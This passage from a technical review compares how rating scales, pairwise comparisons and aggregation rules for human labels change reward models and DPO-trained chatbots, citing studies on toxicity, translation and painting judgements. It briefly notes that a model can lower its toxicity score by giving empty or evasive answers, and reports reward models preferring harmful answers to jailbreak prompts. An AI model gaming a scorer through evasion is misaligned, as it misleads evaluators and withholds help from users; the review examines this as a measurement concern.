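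This view handles the Pell Grant example well, because a developer can write a rule that the chatbot should tell students about aid they may qualify for, without waiting for low-income students to outvote everyone else. People outside the company can read such a rule and object to it, while the compromise inside a pooled reward is hard to inspect. Annotators also aren't an electorate, since nobody chose them to represent the users and most will never be affected by the result.

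But somebody has to write the standard. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written "constitution" for an AI system is itself made by combining people's principles, which again raises the question of whose views count. Developers can ask the public, as in collective constitutional AI, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process has no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on what is known about voting.

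A standard with several goals also needs a rule for combining them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter. Their results then imply that a reward model can give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Pareto optimality matters more when combining principles than when combining annotators, because unanimity is common among three principles but rare among hundreds of annotators.

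Siththaranjan and colleagues show what can happen when a developer pools two goals without ranking them. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF comparisons labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness, or a mixture of the two. GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data so that the prompt didn't reveal which goal applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

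| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the model predicted a range of possible rewards for each answer, and the researchers scored the answer by the bottom 1% of that range. An answer that is excellent by one goal and terrible by the other then gets a low score, so a terrible result on either goal is close to a veto. This scoring roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and slightly reduced helpfulness.

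A developer could state such a priority directly in a written standard, and probably should for drug doses or dangerous requests. A written standard is much less useful for choosing between two good poems, unless the developer is willing to specify which kind of poem people ought to like.

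## What the label format and the aggregation rule change in the trained model

Researchers can measure the effect of the label format or the aggregation rule by training models on the same judgements and varying only the format or the rule. Few have done this with human labels. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study. In it, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 1,761 prompt-answer pairs all concerned gender. A language model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and was sometimes instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers, and each answer had about three raters.

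Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into training pairs, with the better-rated answer as the preferred one, and used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were "uncensored" versions, so there was plenty of toxicity to reduce. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score fell.

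| Labels used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All ratings, binary scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The experiment supports weaker versions of Ali and colleagues' two conclusions: that binary labels waste information and that disagreement between raters is a signal worth keeping.

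### Five points, three points or two

Ali and colleagues collected ratings only on a five-point scale and derived the coarser scales from them. For the three-point version, they merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". For the binary version, they also dropped the neutral ratings. Annotators given only two options would have had to choose one for the cases they rated neutral, so the results don't show how a binary scale would have performed if annotators had used it. The researchers acknowledge that merging may change what the ratings mean and recommend collecting each format separately.

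The number of training pairs probably changed too. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer was rated higher, not by how much, so the scale matters mainly because it determines which pairs have a winner. Two answers can get different ratings on a five-point scale in ten ways. Merging the ratings on each side of neutral turns two of the ten into ties, and dropping the neutral ratings removes four more, leaving four. If all ten combinations were equally common, the binary data would contain 40% as many pairs as the five-point data, yet it still produced 82% of the fall in toxicity. A comparison with equal numbers of pairs might show no advantage for the finer scale.

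The paper's p-values are also puzzling. They are almost the same, about 0.014, for the five-point scale's lead of 0.044 over the binary scale and its much smaller lead of 0.017 over the three-point scale, but the paper calls only the second lead marginal. One of the two p-values may be a misprint.

These results provide little evidence about graded comparisons, because people rated one answer at a time. If someone rates two answers to the same prompt as toxic on a binary scale, the developer can't tell which is worse, whereas a forced choice between them would show it. When *ResponseRank* added stated preference strength to real comparisons, the gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

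### Keeping every rating

Each participant rated five answers drawn at random, so different people nearly always rated the two answers in a training pair. A rater's strictness therefore doesn't cancel out as it would if one person compared both answers, and a single rating is a very noisy guide to which answer is better.

Majority vote did little to reduce this noise. On a five-point scale, it takes the most common rating, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three who all give different ratings. Suppose three people rate the toxicity of one answer 1, 4 and 5, and three others rate a second answer 2, 2 and 3. The first answer is more toxic on average (3.3 against 2.3). Majority vote gives the second answer a 2 and picks one of the first answer's three ratings at random, so it ranks the first answer as less toxic a third of the time. This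 explains why majority vote did barely better than picking one rating at random (0.158 against 0.146). A majority vote among five people making a forced choice never ties, so this poor result doesn't apply to such panels. Fang and colleagues' reward models, for example, were about as accurate with majority labels as with soft labels.

Tie-breaking can also systematically favour one answer. Chua and colleagues picked a single winner for each of their 107 Malaysian prompts, and the first response won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14. Yet participants had accepted the second response most often, 220 times against 212 for the first and 193 for the third. With only three judgements per response, many prompts must have been tied, and a rule that gives ties to the earlier response would produce this pattern.

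In Ali and colleagues' table, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating separate, even though an average hides disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5, for example, give the same 3 as two neutral ratings. The benefit therefore seems to come from using everyone's ratings to reduce noise, since averaging should have done much worse if the disagreement itself had been the valuable part.

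The result for unanimous ratings mostly reflects how little data was left. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, leaving about 260 with unanimous ratings. If unanimity is equally likely for every answer, only about 2% of pairs have unanimous ratings for both answers. Almost any kind of label would give poor results with so few pairs, so the experiment can't show whether unanimous labels are better or worse than contested ones.

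A language model's scores are a reasonable way to compare these rules, since GPT-4o-mini judged every model and its errors should partly cancel. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. But a model can also lower its toxicity score by giving empty or evasive answers, and the experiments didn't measure helpfulness. The researchers did run a general knowledge test, MMLU, and average scores fell by about one percentage point at most under any scale or rule, so the training didn't do broad damage. (One model, Qwen3-14B, lost 5.5 points with unanimous ratings.)

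A developer who has paid for three ratings of each answer should use all three, either separately or as an average. A finer rating scale probably helps a little when ratings are turned into pairs, perhaps only because it produces fewer ties.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that ratings for emotional awareness were 27% higher from conservatives than from liberals and 44% higher from Black participants than from White participants. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If women's ratings reach a given level of toxicity 50% of the time, men's reach it about 45% of the time. Similarly, if liberals' and White participants' ratings reach a given level of emotional awareness 50% of the time, conservatives' reach it about 56% of the time and Black participants'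 about 59%.

To see whether such differences affect a trained model, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained a separate model on each.

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Difference in the trained models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

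All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models, but training on ratings of one quality didn't produce differences in the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as those trained on men's.

Leniency alone can't explain these results. If conservatives had just rated every answer higher, the order of the answers and the training pairs would have stayed the same. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or some groups must have used the scale in a way that produced noisier pairs.

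The choice of judge is a much bigger problem here than it was for the aggregation rules. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' emotional awareness, and its ratings may reflect a standard closer to that of White liberals. A model could learn exactly what Black participants value and still get a lower score. The study shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but members of a group would have to judge the answers themselves to show which model serves that group better.

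*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looks for the judgements that a majority vote removes. The researchers fitted readable rules to each group's safety labels, and for most groups, some rules identified content that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. They suggest adding those rules to a model of the majority's labels. Because the rules can only make content count as more unsafe, this would protect groups that object to something the majority allows, but not groups that find the majority too cautious.

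### Ratings and comparisons of the same items

Other researchers have collected ratings and comparisons for the same items, which avoids the problem of merged scales. In an early example from machine translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 people rated 800 translations from German on a five-point scale. Another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could choose "no preference".

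| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease of the task, out of 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Correlation of learned reward with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU score of the trained translator (27.0 before training) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

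An alpha of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. People agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. They were more consistent with themselves when making comparisons, but with so few participants, this could be chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier to learn from than comparisons. But ratings had an even larger advantage when the researchers replaced people with an automatic quality score, so human reliability can't fully explain the result. The larger advantage may come from how they simulated comparisons. They put the automatic scores, which run from 0 to 1, straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. A translation that scored 0.1 higher than another got a soft label of just 0.525, and even the largest possible difference gave only 0.73. Multiplying the scores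 by 10 first would have given a much stronger signal.

*Peering Through Preferences* found that ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers conflict about 60% of the time. It converted ratings on a seven-point scale into preferences and checked them against direct choices between the same answers. In the 500 comparisons judged by people, the two formats gave the same result 41% of the time. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and they produced opposite winners in only 14%.

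The conflict between the two formats is about as large as ordinary disagreement between people. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, was 63%. Both figures are low, since unrelated labels with the same share of ties would score about 55%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that newer language-model judges also show widespread conflicts between their scores and their direct comparisons, particularly on harder questions.

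*Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and people then judged these against answers from an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and to 45.1% with the comparisons model. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 points with the comparisons model.

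The researchers conclude that each format looks better when the test uses the same format. With 553 test questions, the comparisons model's lead of 5.9 points is about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence, but the ratings model's lead of 0.7 points is no evidence. Still, most benchmarks for reward models, including RewardBench, test choices between two answers, so they may favour models trained on comparisons. The comparisons cost $600 to collect, and the ratings $150.

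*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the best comparison for chatbots, because its annotators gave both ratings and graded preferences for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness rating, and it scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Models trained with their weighted Bradley–Terry loss and the ordinary one scored 92.7% and 91.5%. RewardBench has about 3,000 questions, so the 0.3-point difference between the top two scores could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the training uses all the information in the labels.

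They also found in early experiments that preferences calculated from ratings were poor training data for Bradley–Terry models, probably because an annotator can rate two items equally and still prefer one. Ali and colleagues calculated all their preference pairs from ratings, so direct comparisons might have worked better.

Ratings still make it easier to discard bad answers, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A model trained on ratings usually predicts scores between 0 and 4, so a developer can set a cut-off. The rewards from the best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to those for other answers to the same prompt.

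*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) repeats the comparison with experts. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each type of painting, and gave both ratings from 1 to 5 and three-valued preferences. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from preferences (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which would favour comparisons, but the researchers report that the advantage remained with equal numbers of judgements. Part of the advantage may come from the coarseness of the ratings, since a five-point scale can't rank 50 paintings without many ties.

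The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can process images, on its own judgements of unlabelled paintings. They then measured how well its scores correlated with the experts'.

| Training labels, all from the model itself | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| Ratings | 0.557 |
| Majority verdicts from comparisons | 0.628 |
| Scores calculated from comparisons | 0.709 |

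These are large differences for a change of format. However, the experts' final scores came mainly from their own comparisons, which probably helped the models trained on comparisons. The method in the last row also gave more weight to the labels it was more confident about, so the format isn't responsible for the whole improvement.

### Format compared with other choices

Three of these studies also changed something other than the format, so the effects can be compared on the same scale.

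| Study and measure | Effect of the label format | Effect of other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, toxicity from 0 to 1 | 0.044 (five-point or binary) | 0.035 (women's or men's ratings); 0.096 (all ratings or one per answer); 0.139 (DPO or GRPO) |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, BLEU | 0.3 (ratings or comparisons) | 0.6 (learning a reward model first or training on the ratings directly); 4.3 (unlimited exact scores or a reward model learned from 800) |
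| Wang and colleagues, Arena Hard | 0.1 (DPO with or without weighting by preference strength) | 32.1 (REINFORCE or the best version of DPO) |

The amount of feedback mattered more than its format in both studies that measured it. In Ali and colleagues' data, collecting about three ratings per answer instead of one improved the result twice as much as replacing a binary scale with a five-point one. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, unlimited feedback improved the result more than ten times as much as the better format did, but this feedback was simulated and free of noise.

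When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent raters, agreement on the ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.51, a far larger change than any due to label format. But the translator trained on these ratings had the same BLEU score as before, 28.1.

The training method had the largest effect in the studies by Ali and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who disagree about which method is better. Ali and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several new answers to each prompt. The paper's reward formula starts from a human rating, but no participant had rated the new answers that GRPO has to reward. It isn't clear how those answers got their rewards, so the result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

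Wang and colleagues used a strong reward model to score new answers, and training with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE reached 85.0 on Arena Hard. The three versions of DPO scored about 53, slightly below the 55.7 of the model they started from. The REINFORCE model wrote answers about 45% longer, which language-model judges often favour, but it also scored higher on a benchmark that corrects for length (57.6 to 41.1). The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered far more than the label format, since PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, scored only 58.6 with the same reward model.

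Dataset quality can matter as much as label format. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% and one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. HH-RLHF is by far the larger dataset, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the lower scores. On the same questions, their own models scored 84.2% when trained on ratings, 83.5% on comparisons weighted by strength of preference, and 80.3% on comparisons that ignored strength.
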